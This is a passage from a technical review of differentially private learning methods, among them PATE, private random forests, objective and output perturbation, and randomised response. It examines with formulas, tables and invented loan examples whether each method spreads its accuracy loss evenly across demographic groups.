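They concluded that PATE also harms under-represented groups, but much less than DP-SGD does. Almost all the evidence for this comes from MNIST. On SVHN, both algorithms did worse on eights than random guessing among ten digits would, although PATE's results varied less between runs.

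Uniyal and colleagues chart the accuracy for each digit but don't include a non-private model. Both algorithms would have the same non-private baseline, so PATE's higher accuracy on eights means it lost less accuracy on them than the other algorithm did. Without the baseline, however, readers cannot calculate how close PATE came to equal loss across digits.

Some of PATE's advantage may come from the learning rates, which were 0.05 for PATE and 0.01 for DP-SGD. The MNIST replication showed that a low learning rate can greatly increase DP-SGD's loss on eights.

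However, when Uniyal and colleagues separately tested PATE with 1, 10, 50, 100 and 250 teachers at ε = 5, the ensemble of 10 had the highest accuracy and the most even results. With 50 teachers, overall accuracy fell and accuracy on eights dropped further behind. Accuracy on eights was close to zero with 250 teachers on MNIST and with 100 on SVHN. On MNIST, each teacher had an average of 50 eights in the ensemble of 10, 10 in the ensemble of 50 and only 2 in the ensemble of 250. The best ensemble size for a rare group can therefore be far smaller than the size that protects best against noise.

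No new test of PATE's accuracy by group appears to have come out since the start of 2025, and recent papers rely on older comparisons. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) cites Uniyal and colleagues for the view that PATE outperforms DP-SGD at the same privacy budget. That conclusion is broad for a study of two datasets of digits, especially since both algorithms failed on the rare class in one of them. According to *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), PATE generally performs well when the ensemble can reduce the effects of class imbalance. The tests with different numbers of teachers suggest that this is hard to do when a class is very small.

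### What the public data contribute

The public data give PATE an advantage over DP-SGD. In the original MNIST experiment, the student had 9,000 public images, and the teachers labelled 100 of them. The student reached 98.0% accuracy, nearly 5 points higher than the noisy votes, because it also learned from the unlabelled images. A fairer test would let DP-SGD use the public images too, for example through public pretraining, which a later section covers.

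The public data may not help every group equally. If they include few members of a minority, the student gets few labels for that minority, even if the teachers vote accurately. Papernot and colleagues met a similar problem in a task with 150 kinds of printed character, some at least five times as common as others. They expected the rarer characters to require more queries, which use more of the privacy budget. Even a model trained on 200,000 queries was only 77% accurate, compared with 82.2% for the non-private model.

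The people in the public data also get no privacy protection, and some organisations have no public data. Uniyal and colleagues give the example of a medical task for which no patient notes are public.

Equal values of ε may also have been calculated in different ways. PATE's tighter calculation depends on how strongly the teachers agreed, so the ε itself reveals a little about the private data. Publishing it safely requires extra noise, which the 2016 experiments did not add. For MNIST, the scale of that noise would have been less than 0.5.

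### Which groups lose accuracy to the vote noise

Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models*, analysed how flipped labels affect the student. For logistic regression, they proved that the average distance between the parameters of the noisy and noise-free students is at most

E[Δ] ≤ (1/(mλ)) × Σ p_x ‖x‖

The sum runs over the m public records. For each one, p_x is the probability that noise flips its label and ‖x‖ is the length of its input. The strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the parameters small, is λ. A second result limits the largest difference in excessive risk between any two groups:

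difference ≤ 2G × E[Δ] + ½β × E[Δ²]

G is the length of the longest average gradient among the groups, and β is the highest limit on any group's curvature. Long inputs can increase every part of this bound, much as they can make a group more vulnerable under DP-SGD.

Both formulas are only upper bounds, but the experiments give more direct evidence that close votes reduce accuracy. On credit card data, records closer to the decision boundary had higher flip probabilities, which went with higher excessive risk. Using more teachers or stronger regularisation narrowed the difference between the two groups' risks, but stronger regularisation could reduce accuracy.

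These experiments measured loss as the share of wrong predictions, so excessive risk here means lost accuracy. The baseline was a student trained on the same teachers' votes without noise, rather than a model trained on all the private records, so the results leave out any accuracy lost by splitting the data. If every teacher misclassifies a rare group, noise can hardly reduce the group's accuracy further, and its excessive risk can be close to zero. This explains how larger ensembles could look fairer to Tran and Fioretto while accuracy on the eights fell almost to zero in Uniyal and colleagues' experiment.

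Tran and Fioretto proposed giving the student the noisy vote shares instead of the winning label. For the minority application in the example, the shares would change from 52% and 48% to 46% and 56%, a much smaller error than a switch from "will repay" to "will default". On the credit card data and a set of face photographs, these "soft labels" reduced the difference in excessive risk between groups. Accuracy was similar or better, and the method needed no group labels.

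Soft labels reportedly use no more of the privacy budget than ordinary PATE. This is true under basic accounting, which already covers all the noisy counts. But the tighter calculation that reduced ε from 5.80 to 2.04 only helps when one outcome is very likely, and no single set of noisy vote shares is. Soft labels may therefore need more noise than hard labels to reach the same published ε.

Another option is to discard close votes. The 2018 version of PATE adds separate noise to the leading count and labels a record only if the result reaches a threshold. With the MNIST settings for 250 teachers (a threshold of 200 and noise with a standard deviation of 150), the majority application in the example would pass 61% of the time and the minority application 32%. The student would avoid many wrong labels, but applications like the minority one would be labelled about half as often as those like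 the majority one. Tran and Fioretto warned that selective voting could create this sampling bias, though they did not test it.

### Private random forests

A decision tree sorts records through a series of questions, such as whether an applicant's income exceeds some amount. Each record ends up in a "leaf", where the tree predicts the most common outcome among the training records that landed there. A random forest combines the predictions of many trees.

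Random forests can serve as PATE's teachers. Papernot and colleagues trained 250 of them on the Adult census data and obtained a student with 83% accuracy at ε = 2.66, compared with 85% without privacy, but they did not report accuracy separately for men and women. Other private forests need no public data because they add noise inside the trees. If the noise is added to the counts in each leaf, a leaf with 300 repaid loans and 100 defaults will probably keep its prediction, while one with three repaid loans and one default could easily switch. Small groups are more likely to depend on leaves with few records.

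The July 2026 audit in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* tested private forests from IBM's differential privacy library. The guarantee protected the training records, with ε set to 1, 10 or 50, and to 3 and 5 in further tests. The researchers divided each dataset into four subpopulations by whether people belonged to a privileged group and whether their true outcome was favourable. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a private forest replaced an ordinary one. An asterisk marks a subpopulation for which the private forest's accuracy was below 5%.

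| Dataset | ε | Unprivileged, unfavourable | Privileged, unfavourable | Unprivileged, favourable | Privileged, favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 3 | −25.8* | +4.1 | +3.5 | −0.6 |
| Artificial data | 5 | −25.8* | +4.2 | +3.5 | −0.6 |
| Compas, by race | 3 | +11.2 | +9.7 | −32.4 | −29.1 |
| Compas, by race | 5 | +8.8 | +9.6 | −30.8 | −27.8 |
| Bank marketing, by age | Not stated | +14.0 | +3.4 | −55.5* | −42.6* |
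| Medical expenditure, by race | Not stated | +3.3 | +6.5 | −31.7* | −38.5* |

The artificial data give the clearest example of harm to a small subpopulation. Unprivileged people with unfavourable outcomes made up about 2% of the 2,500 records, and accuracy for them fell nearly to zero. Accuracy for the other three subpopulations, which made up 18% to 40% each, changed by less than 5 points.

In the real datasets, by contrast, people with favourable outcomes lost accuracy in both the privileged and unprivileged groups, and people with unfavourable outcomes gained it. Everyone in a subpopulation has the same true outcome, so the private forest must have predicted unfavourable outcomes more often in both groups. On Compas at ε = 3, the losses for people with favourable outcomes differed by only 3.3 points between the races, and most of the inequality was between outcomes. The audit also found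 that standard fairness measures often improved under privacy because accuracy had fallen for all groups.

Combining privacy with an algorithm designed to improve fairness did not reliably help. On Compas at ε = 3, one such algorithm, exponentiated gradient reduction, increased the losses for people with favourable outcomes to 56.2 points in the unprivileged group and 48.7 in the privileged group.

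Raising ε from 3 to 5 changed these losses very little, so the amount of noise may not be their main cause. The private forests reused the ordinary forests' settings, including a maximum depth of about half the number of features. For the bank marketing data, that allowed up to 29 questions in a row, which can leave very few records in each leaf. Shallower trees might lose less accuracy, but the audit did not tune the private forests separately.

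## Noise in the objective or in the finished parameters

For simple models such as logistic regression, a developer can make training private by adding noise once. Objective perturbation adds it to the function that training minimises, and output perturbation adds it to the finished parameters. Neither needs the repeated noise of DP-SGD or the public data of PATE. There is good theory on how output perturbation affects different groups, but very little evidence about objective perturbation on its own.

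### Objective perturbation

Kamalika Chaudhuri and Claire Monteleoni introduced objective perturbation for logistic regression in 2008, according to *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024). Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, extended it to other classifiers. The developer draws a random vector b and minimises

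J(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (1/n) bᵀθ

The first term is the average loss over n records, and the second is regularisation of strength λ. The third adds noise through a random vector b, which tilts the function in a random direction and so moves its minimum. For a model with d parameters, the average length of b is about 2d/ε.

Convexity is essential to the privacy guarantee. A convex loss plus this regularisation has exactly one minimum, where the slope is zero. For a given dataset, only one b could therefore have produced the published parameters:

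b = −Σ ∇ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i) − nλθ

Suppose Maria's record replaces someone else's in the bank's data. If no record's gradient is longer than 1, the b that leads to the same θ moves by a distance of at most 2. The probability density of b is proportional to e^(−ε‖b‖/2), so that density changes by a factor of at most e^ε. A full proof also needs a small correction for the curvature of the loss. For logistic regression, *DP-UTIL* (2021) gives the conditions as inputs of length at most 1 and labels of −1 or 1.

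Chaudhuri and colleagues found, in both theory and experiments, that objective perturbation performs better overall than output perturbation at the same level of privacy. They did not examine how the performance loss is divided between groups.

### The functional mechanism

The functional mechanism, which Jun Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2012, adds noise to every coefficient of the objective instead of adding one random tilt. This requires an objective with a limited number of coefficients. For logistic regression with parameters w, inputs x and labels y of 0 or 1, it works as follows:

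1. Write the loss on one record as log(1 + e^z) − yz, where z = xᵀw.
2. Replace the logarithm with its second-degree Taylor expansion around zero: log(1 + e^z) ≈ log 2 + z/2 + z²/8.
3. Add up the result over all records: f(w) ≈ n log 2 + Σ (½ − y_i) x_iᵀw + ⅛ Σ (x_iᵀw)².
4. Add Laplace noise of scale Δ/ε to each coefficient of w, where Δ is the sensitivity.
5. Minimise the noisy polynomial.

The approximation is close for uncertain predictions but less accurate for confident ones. At z = 1 it gives 1.318 instead of 1.313, and at z = 4 it gives 4.69 instead of 4.02.

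If each of the d features lies between 0 and 1, one record can contribute at most d/2 to the first-degree coefficients and d²/8 to the second-degree ones. Replacing a record can change the total by twice as much, so

Δ = 2(d/2 + d²/8) = d²/4 + d

With 40 features, Δ is 440, which allows for all 40 features equaling 1 for the same person. But several features usually encode the options of a single question, such as marital status, and only one option can apply. A record with answers to 12 such questions could change the coefficients by at most 48, so the standard formula can lead to far more noise than necessary.

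An invented example shows how the noise can affect a small group. A bank has 1,000 applicants in group A and 20 in group B, and 70% of each group repay. The model has one parameter for each group. Here Δ is 3, so at ε = 1 the noise in each coefficient has an average size of 3. Suppose the noise adds 3 to every coefficient in the table. For simplicity, the example leaves out noise in the coefficient of the product of the two parameters.

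| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Objective without noise | 125w² − 200w | 2.5w² − 4w |
| Predicted chance of repayment | 69% | 69% |
| Objective with noise | 128w² − 197w | 5.5w² − w |
| Predicted chance of repayment | 68% | 52% |

The same noise hardly changes the prediction for group A but moves group B's close to 50%. If the noise had subtracted 3 from the second-degree coefficients, group B's coefficient would have become −0.5, and the objective would have had no minimum. The developer would then have to repair the objective, for example with extra regularisation.

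### Adding a fairness penalty

Xu, Yuan and Wu (2019), in *Achieving Differential Privacy and Fairness in Logistic Regression*, combined the functional mechanism with a penalty for treating groups differently. Their first algorithm, PFLR, adds this term to the objective:

|Σ (s_i − s̄) x_iᵀw|

Here s_i is 1 for one sex and 0 for the other, and s̄ is its average. The penalty is zero when the average man and the average woman have the same score, so they are on the same side of the decision boundary and equally far from it.

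The penalty depends on private data, so it raises the sensitivity to d²/4 + 3d. A second algorithm, PFLR*, avoids this by building the penalty into the noise. It uses part of the privacy budget to estimate Σ (s_i − s̄) x_i privately, then adds noise centered on that estimate to the first-degree coefficients.

The tests used the Adult (45,222 records) and Dutch (60,420 records) census data. Each cell below gives overall accuracy and then the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions, in percentage points. All figures are averages of ten runs.

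| Dataset | ε | No penalty | PFLR | PFLR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.1 | 62.6% / 8.8 | 61.7% / 3.5 | 74.9% / 0.3 |
| Adult | 1 | 72.4% / 5.0 | 74.0% / 2.1 | 75.5% / 0.5 |
| Adult | 10 | 72.7% / 14.6 | 76.3% / 3.4 | 76.3% / 2.0 |
| Adult | 100 | 83.0% / 16.2 | 78.4% / 3.3 | 79.1% / 2.3 |
| Dutch | 0.1 | 52.4% / 3.2 | 50.7% / 4.4 | 61.6% / 5.2 |
| Dutch | 1 | 64.1% / 7.4 | 62.8% / 2.1 | 64.8% / 4.6 |
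| Dutch | 10 | 72.4% / 13.5 | 72.8% / 2.1 | 70.8% / 2.2 |
| Dutch | 100 | 81.5% / 16.9 | 76.8% / 3.0 | 76.2% / 2.5 |

Without privacy or a penalty, accuracy was 83.8% on Adult and 81.6% on Dutch, with gaps of 15.8 and 17.5 points. The penalty alone cut the gaps to 1.0 and 3.0 points, while the functional mechanism alone, at ε = 100, left them almost unchanged. The penalty therefore accounts for the smaller gap in a model that still works well. Strong noise without a penalty also narrowed the gap, but Xu and colleagues (2019) attribute this mostly to low accuracy.

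Low accuracy also complicates the results with a penalty. A model that predicted a low income for everyone in the Adult data would be about 75% accurate and have no gap. PFLR* came very close to that accuracy and gap at ε = 0.1 and ε = 1, so it may have learned little more than to predict a low income for everyone.

The paper attributes the higher accuracy of PFLR* to lower noise, but the stated settings give PFLR* more noise than PFLR. With 40 features, PFLR* adds less noise only if at least 85% of the privacy budget goes to the objective. At ε = 1, the researchers assigned the objective half the budget, which gives a noise scale of 880, compared with 520 for PFLR. The printed algorithm instead divides by the whole budget, which would reduce the scale to 440 but raise the total ε to 1.5.

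### Different noise for different features

*Differentially Private and Fair Classification via Calibrated Functional Mechanism* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) keeps the penalty but changes how the noise varies across features. Removing sex from the data does not remove its influence if other features, such as marital status, are correlated with it. The paper's algorithm, PDFC, therefore gives one chosen feature a separate privacy budget, so that the feature's coefficients can get more noise than the others.

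A second algorithm, ADFC, does the same with Gaussian noise, which requires a non-zero δ but can be much smaller. For a plain logistic regression with 13 features, ε = 1 and δ = 0.001, the standard deviation of the noise in each coefficient falls from about 78 to about 18.

Ding and colleagues tested both algorithms on Adult and on 370,000 US census records, with sex as the protected attribute. The table gives the gap in positive predictions, in percentage points. Without privacy or a penalty, the gap was 18.7 on Adult and 19.1 on the US data.

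| ε | Adult: PFLR* | Adult: PDFC | Adult: ADFC | US: PFLR* | US: PDFC | US: ADFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 14.6 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 4.5 |

The paper concludes that PDFC and ADFC have smaller gaps than PFLR* in most cases. That is true of all eight comparisons on the US data but only one of eight on Adult. The results on Adult at ε = 0.01 also varied too much between runs to rank the algorithms (standard deviations of 9.5 to 13.1 points).

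ADFC was more accurate than PFLR* on Adult at every privacy budget ε, while PDFC was more accurate only when ε was small. However, ADFC's privacy guarantee is weak because, with roughly 39,000 people in the Adult training set, a δ of 0.001 allows an expected 39 exposed records in the worst case.

### Whether these results show equal loss

The 2019 study reports accuracy only for the whole population, and the gap it measures is the one that defines demographic parity. It therefore does not show that private logistic regression can achieve "empirical risk parity", meaning the same average loss for every group, although Yao and Juarez cite it as proof of this in their 2025 survey. The study calls the gap it measures the "risk difference", which may have caused the confusion.

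Depeng Xu and Xintao Wu, who co-wrote the 2019 study, later classified it differently. In their 2020 paper on DPSGD-F, Xu and colleagues list it, along with the work of Ding and colleagues, among methods for demographic parity within a single private model. They treat the accuracy each group loses to privacy as a separate problem.

The two standards can differ widely. Predicting a low income for everyone in the Adult data satisfies demographic parity perfectly, but it reduces accuracy more for men than for women, as the DP-SGD model described earlier does.

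Objective perturbation without a penalty might still reduce accuracy equally across groups, but none of the 20 studies in Yao and Juarez's survey measured this. The closest evidence is the "no penalty" column above, which doesn't report accuracy separately for men and women. Ding and colleagues also ran the functional mechanism without a penalty on the US data, but they too reported only overall accuracy.

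### Output perturbation

The amount of noise in output perturbation depends on how far one record can move the minimum of the training objective. If no record's gradient is longer than 1, replacing a record changes the average gradient by at most 2/n. Regularisation of strength λ makes the slope of the objective grow by at least λ for each unit of distance from the minimum. The minimum can therefore move by at most

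Δ = 2/(nλ)

With 10,000 records and λ = 0.01, the limit is 0.02. Stronger regularisation reduces the noise but also restricts what the model can learn.

Chaudhuri and colleagues' privacy proof for output perturbation required a differentiable loss. *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (2015) removed that condition, though the loss must still be convex. This extended the privacy guarantee to support vector machines, classifiers whose loss is not differentiable everywhere.

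Tran and colleagues analysed how this noise affects each group. Let the noise in each parameter have variance Δ²σ², and let H_a again be the Hessian of group a's loss. The same Taylor expansion as for DP-SGD then gives

R(a) ≈ ½ Δ²σ² Tr(H_a)

This has the same form as the noise part of the formula for DP-SGD, but there is no clipping part. Group size does not appear in the formula either, although it can affect the curvature by influencing where the minimum lies. The distance between a group's excessive risk and the population's is therefore

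ξ_a ≈ ½ Δ²σ² |Tr(H_a) − Tr(H)|

This distance is approximately zero when the groups have equal curvature, but unequal curvature produces unequal excessive risk. Doubling ε halves σ, which reduces the distance to about a quarter of its previous value but does not change the ratio between the groups' risks.

Tran and colleagues tested the theorem with logistic regression on two datasets, using values of ε from 0.005 to 0.5 and 100 runs for each result. Groups with larger traces tended to have larger excessive risk, and the relationship weakened as ε grew.

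### When output perturbation gives equal excessive risk

The theorem is exact for linear models with the squared loss, (θᵀx − y)². The trace is then twice the average squared length of the group's inputs and does not depend on the labels or the parameters. If that average is the same for every group, output perturbation raises every group's expected loss by the same amount.

Tran and colleagues state the condition as equal average length, but their derivation requires equal average squared length. Suppose every input in one group has length 1, while another group's inputs are split evenly between lengths 0.5 and 1.5. Both groups have an average length of 1, but their average squared lengths are 1 and 1.25, so the second group's excessive risk is 25% higher.

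A developer can meet the condition by rescaling each group's inputs separately. Making a prediction would then require knowing the person's group, which may be illegal or impractical. The result also guarantees equal changes in loss, not in accuracy.

### Comparing the two methods on one example

A similar expansion gives a rough idea of how objective perturbation might behave. If the objective is nearly quadratic, the random linear term moves the minimum by about −H⁻¹b/n, where H is the Hessian of the regularised objective. The shift is largest in directions where the objective is flat. Features specific to a small group often lie in these directions, because few records contribute to the curvature there.

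The next table illustrates the difference using the invented bank data, with 1,000 applicants in group A, 20 in group B, λ = 0.01 and ε = 1. The shift is the standard deviation of the change in each group's parameter.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Output perturbation: shift | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Output perturbation: excessive risk | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| Objective perturbation: shift | 0.016 | 0.24 |
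| Objective perturbation: excessive risk | 0.00003 | 0.007 |

Objective perturbation is better for both groups, which agrees with Chaudhuri and colleagues' finding about overall performance. But nearly all of its loss falls on the small group, whereas output perturbation's losses are nearly equal because it makes predictions for group A much worse. The example has only two parameters and the calculation is approximate, so it can't replace an experiment on real data.

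### A bound on the change in fairness

Tran and colleagues' theorem compares groups by their expected loss. *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (Mangold, Perrot and colleagues, 2023) bounds the change in measures based on the classifier's decisions.

One of these measures, accuracy parity, is a group's accuracy minus the accuracy of the whole population. If privacy lowers a group's accuracy by 8 points and the population's by 5, the measure changes by 3 points. Limiting this change therefore limits how far a group's accuracy loss can differ from the population's, which is what the standard of equal utility loss requires.

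The proof starts from the confidence margin, which is the model's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. In a linear model, if two sets of parameters are a distance r apart, the margin for an input x can differ by at most 2‖x‖r. For an input of length 1 and a distance of 0.05, the limit is 0.1. A record with a margin of 0.3 is safe, but one with a margin of 0.06 could change from right to wrong. Applying this to everyone in group k gives

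change in the group's accuracy ≤ r × E[2‖x‖/|margin|]

where E is the average over the group. The limit is small for a group whose members are mostly far from the decision boundary.

The other part of the proof limits r. Suppose the objective has strong convexity μ (λ in the earlier formulas), each record's gradient has length at most Λ, and the model has p parameters. With probability at least 1 − ζ, output perturbation moves the parameters by at most

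r ≤ Λ √(32 p log(1.25/δ) log(2/ζ)) / (μnε)

Combining the two parts shows that the change in fairness shrinks at a rate of √p/n, apart from logarithmic factors. Yao and Juarez give a slower rate, √(p/n). Increasing the data from 10,000 to 1,000,000 records reduces the correct bound by a factor of about 100, but theirs by a factor of only 10.

### Results on CelebA and folktables

Mangold and colleagues calculated the bound for regularised logistic regression on CelebA and on folktables, a large dataset drawn from the US census. The CelebA model used 38 descriptive labels for each photograph, not the image. The two groups were men and women, ε was 1, and δ was 1/n². The table gives limits in percentage points that hold with 99% probability. The fairness figures are averages over groups.

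| | CelebA | Folktables |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | 182,339 | 1,498,050 |
| Change in accuracy parity | 9.75 | 0.26 |
| Change in demographic parity | 9.75 | 0.26 |
| Change in equalized odds | 9.75 | 0.26 |
| Change in overall accuracy | 4.87 | 0.13 |

When there are two groups, their accuracy losses can differ by at most twice the average change in accuracy parity. This limit is 19.5 points on CelebA and about 0.5 points on folktables. The folktables result is strong evidence that both groups lose nearly the same amount of accuracy in that setting. The CelebA limit is too loose to show this, although the real difference may be much smaller.

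The researchers also trained 100 private models for each dataset size n and privacy budget ε they tested. The models' fairness and accuracy approached the non-private values as n and ε grew. They followed the same trend as the bound but changed less. At ε = 1, the bound was informative only for datasets of about 100,000 records or more.

The strong regularisation (μ = 1) keeps the noise low but also restricts the non-private model used for comparison. Accuracy that a group loses to regularisation does not count as a loss from privacy, so the limits do not show how either group would fare under a less restricted model.

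Yao and Juarez report that these experiments found no significant difference between output perturbation and DP-SGD. However, all the private models in the paper published at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning come from output perturbation. DP-SGD appears only in the theory, where its upper bound has the same √p/n rate as the one for output perturbation, which does not show that the two methods cause equal losses. The theorem also assumes that gradients are already limited in length, so its bound does not account for clipping, one of the main sources of unequal loss in practice.

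### Why the results do not carry over to deep networks

The loss of a deep network is not convex and usually has many minima. Replacing one record can lead training to a different minimum far away, so the formula 2/(nλ) no longer limits how far the parameters can move. Without that limit, a developer cannot tell how much noise output perturbation needs. The proof for standard objective perturbation requires a single minimum that the developer can find exactly, but training a deep network normally stops before it reaches any exact minimum.

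The functional mechanism is also hard to apply in practice. The small network in the MNIST experiments has 431,000 parameters, so even a second-degree polynomial would have about 93 billion coefficients, each needing its own noise. A second-degree expansion around zero would also poorly approximate a network with several layers.

Tran and colleagues' curvature formula might still describe the effect of very small random shifts in the parameters of a network with a smooth loss. But shifts that small are not guaranteed to protect anyone's record, so the formula would not necessarily describe a private algorithm.

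Mangold and colleagues' result about margins comes closest to applying to deep networks, because it holds for any two models whose margins change smoothly with their parameters. Using it for a deep network would require a bound on the distance between the private and non-private parameters, and Mangold and colleagues describe finding a tight one as a challenging open problem.

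## Noise added when the data are collected

Adding noise to the data works with any kind of model, including deep networks, which output perturbation cannot handle. Each person randomises their own answers before sending them, so the privacy guarantee is in place before training begins. The guarantee covers only the randomised answers, which in fairness studies are usually a small part of each record.

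### Randomised response

Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes a simple version with two coins. If the first coin lands tails, the record contains the true answer. If it lands heads, a second coin decides between "yes" and "no". A respondent therefore reports "yes" with probability 0.75 if that is the true answer and 0.25 if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.10.

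For a question with k possible answers, a person reports the true one with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

and each of the others with probability 1/(e^ε + k − 1). The first probability is e^ε times the second, which is the most that LDP allows. At ε = 1, the report is true 73% of the time for a question with two answers, 35% for one with six and less than 4% for one with 74, the number of different ages in one version of the Adult data.

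Suppose the bank asks 1,000 applicants which group they belong to, using ε = ln 3, and 100 of them belong to a minority. On average, the reports look like this:

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| True members | 100 | 900 |
| People who report this group | 300 | 700 |
| True members among them | 75 (25%) | 675 (96%) |

Everyone has the same chance of giving a false answer, but three quarters of the people recorded as minority members belong to the majority, while only 4% of those recorded as majority members belong to the minority.

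The bank can still estimate the minority's true share, π, but it cannot tell which individual reports are true. The expected share of minority reports is 0.75π + 0.25(1 − π), and setting this equal to 30% gives π = 10%.

Differences between the groups are also smaller in the randomised data. If 80% of the majority and 60% of the minority repay their loans, the repayment rates in the reported groups are 79% and 75%. The gap in the training data is 4 points instead of 20, so treating the groups differently improves a model's accuracy on that data less.

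### How much of each record is noisy

Some researchers randomise only the protected attribute. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) randomises reports of six race and ethnicity categories to measure the fairness of models already in use. Three other studies examine classifiers trained on data with a noisy protected attribute: *When Fairness Meets Privacy* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023), *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy* (Makhlouf and Arcolezi, 2024) and *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy* (Ghoukasian and Asoodeh, 2025).

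Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023) randomise several attributes in *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness*, as do Makhlouf, Arcolezi and colleagues (2023) in *On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness*. In *Randomized Response Has No Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Carey, Bhaila and Wu (2023) randomise the labels, three other columns, or both.

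| Study | Noisy columns | Datasets | ε | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey and colleagues | Label; age, sex and race; or all four | UTKFace, CI-MNIST, ACSIncome, ACSEmployment | 0.001 to 5 per column | Change in each group's accuracy |
| Arcolezi and colleagues | Four attributes | Adult, ACSCoverage, LSAC | 0.25 to 50 in total | Gaps within each model |
| Makhlouf and colleagues | One attribute, or several | Artificial data, Compas, Adult | 0.1 to 16 in total | Gaps within each model, with separate results for each group |
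| Makhlouf and Arcolezi | Protected attribute | Artificial data, Compas, Adult, LSAC, German credit | 0.1 to 16 | Gaps in positive predictions and true positive rates |
| Chen and colleagues | Protected attribute | Adult, Compas | 0.5 to 5 | Gaps in positive predictions and true positive rates |
| Ghoukasian and Asoodeh | Protected attribute | Adult, LSAC, Compas and three others | Several values, including 1 | Mainly gaps in positive predictions and true positive rates |

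Only Carey and colleagues set out to measure equal utility loss. None of the six studies randomised the whole record.

### Accuracy losses from noisy labels

Carey and colleagues corrected for the noise during training. For images, they converted the model's predictions into predictions of the noisy label. For example, if the model gives a 90% chance that a face is a woman's and the noisy label is correct 75% of the time, the noisy label should be "woman" with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%. The training loss compares this 70% with the noisy label. For census data, they used the known noise probabilities to reconstruct the original distribution of records.

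The next table gives results for noisy labels, with one type of model per dataset. UTKFace contains photographs of faces, and the task was to classify gender. CI-MNIST contains handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, which stand in for groups. The last four columns give the size of the change in each group's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Groups | Accuracy without privacy | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
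|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | White / non-white | 76.8% / 76.8% | 25.4 / 25.4 | 18.7 / 18.7 | 1.4 / 0.6 | 0.9 / 0.3 |
| CI-MNIST | Red / blue | 86.2% / 76.1% | 74.1 / 62.7 | 70.9 / 62.0 | 5.5 / 5.1 | 0.7 / 1.2 |
| ACSIncome | Men / women | 72.3% / 72.7% | 21.6 / 22.6 | 6.6 / 7.2 | 5.9 / 7.9 | 6.4 / 8.0 |
| ACSEmployment | White / non-white | 59.9% / 63.0% | 10.0 / 13.0 | 8.3 / 10.5 | 3.5 / 6.2 | 3.2 / 5.8 |

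At the strictest privacy budget, the accuracy losses mostly reflect models falling to near-random guessing. On UTKFace, both groups lost exactly 25.4 points, but this left the model 51.4% accurate on a task where guessing would score about 50%. On CI-MNIST, accuracy for both groups fell close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. Accuracy on images with red backgrounds fell 11.4 points more because it had started higher.

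The image results at ε = 1 are much better evidence that both groups lose accuracy equally. Across three types of network and two datasets, the two groups' accuracy losses differed by at most 1.4 points, and most models were almost as accurate as they were without privacy.

The census results are harder to interpret because accuracy changed by 3 to 8 points at ε = 5, where randomised response changes fewer than 1% of binary labels. On ACSIncome, the change for women was larger at ε = 5 than at ε = 0.1, although there was far less noise. Carey and colleagues report absolute values, which do not distinguish gains from losses. The reconstruction step may have raised accuracy in some of these models, in which case their figures do not measure accuracy lost to privacy.

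When noise was added to age, sex and race, the two groups' accuracy changes differed by up to 5.6 points on ACSIncome and 6.4 on ACSEmployment. When noise was also added to the label, they differed by up to 4.4 points on ACSIncome and 8.4 on ACSEmployment. Some of the privacy budgets tested were strict enough to ruin the model, but the 8.4-point difference occurred at ε = 0.5 per column.

Carey and colleagues call the differences negligible because they allow up to 20 points, a threshold they take from the "80% rule" in US discrimination law. That rule compares the rates at which employers select people from different groups, not changes in accuracy. The threshold is also so generous that DP-SGD would meet it on all four census samples in Xu and colleagues' 2020 study, although in each sample one group lost more than twice as much accuracy as the other.

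The experiments did not test very small groups either. Images with blue backgrounds made up 40% of CI-MNIST, whereas the eights in the DP-SGD experiments made up less than 1% of the images. Theory on noisy labels does not cover small groups. Xu et al. (2023) proved in *Binary Classification Under Local Label Differential Privacy Using Randomized Response Mechanisms* that noisy labels slow a neural network's learning by a constant factor, but they analysed only overall error.

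### Smaller gaps in predictions, larger gaps in accuracy

Randomising several attributes often narrows the gap between groups in positive predictions. Arcolezi and colleagues trained models to predict whether people in the Adult data earned more than $26,000. At ε = 0.25, adding noise to sex, race, native country and age reduced the gap between men and women from 37 to about 34 points. Accuracy and the other performance measures fell by about 1%. On Compas, Makhlouf and colleagues found that adding noise to race alone reduced the gap between Black and white defendants from 23 to 15 points, while adding it to race, sex and age eliminated the gap.

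However, noise widened the accuracy gap between groups in several of these experiments, whereas equal utility loss would have left it unchanged. In the ACSCoverage data, the task was to predict whether a person had public health insurance. Without privacy, the model was 17 points more accurate for people with disabilities than for others, and adding noise increased the difference to 30 points. The two groups' accuracy changes therefore differed by 13 points, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of "no disparate impact" in the paper's title.

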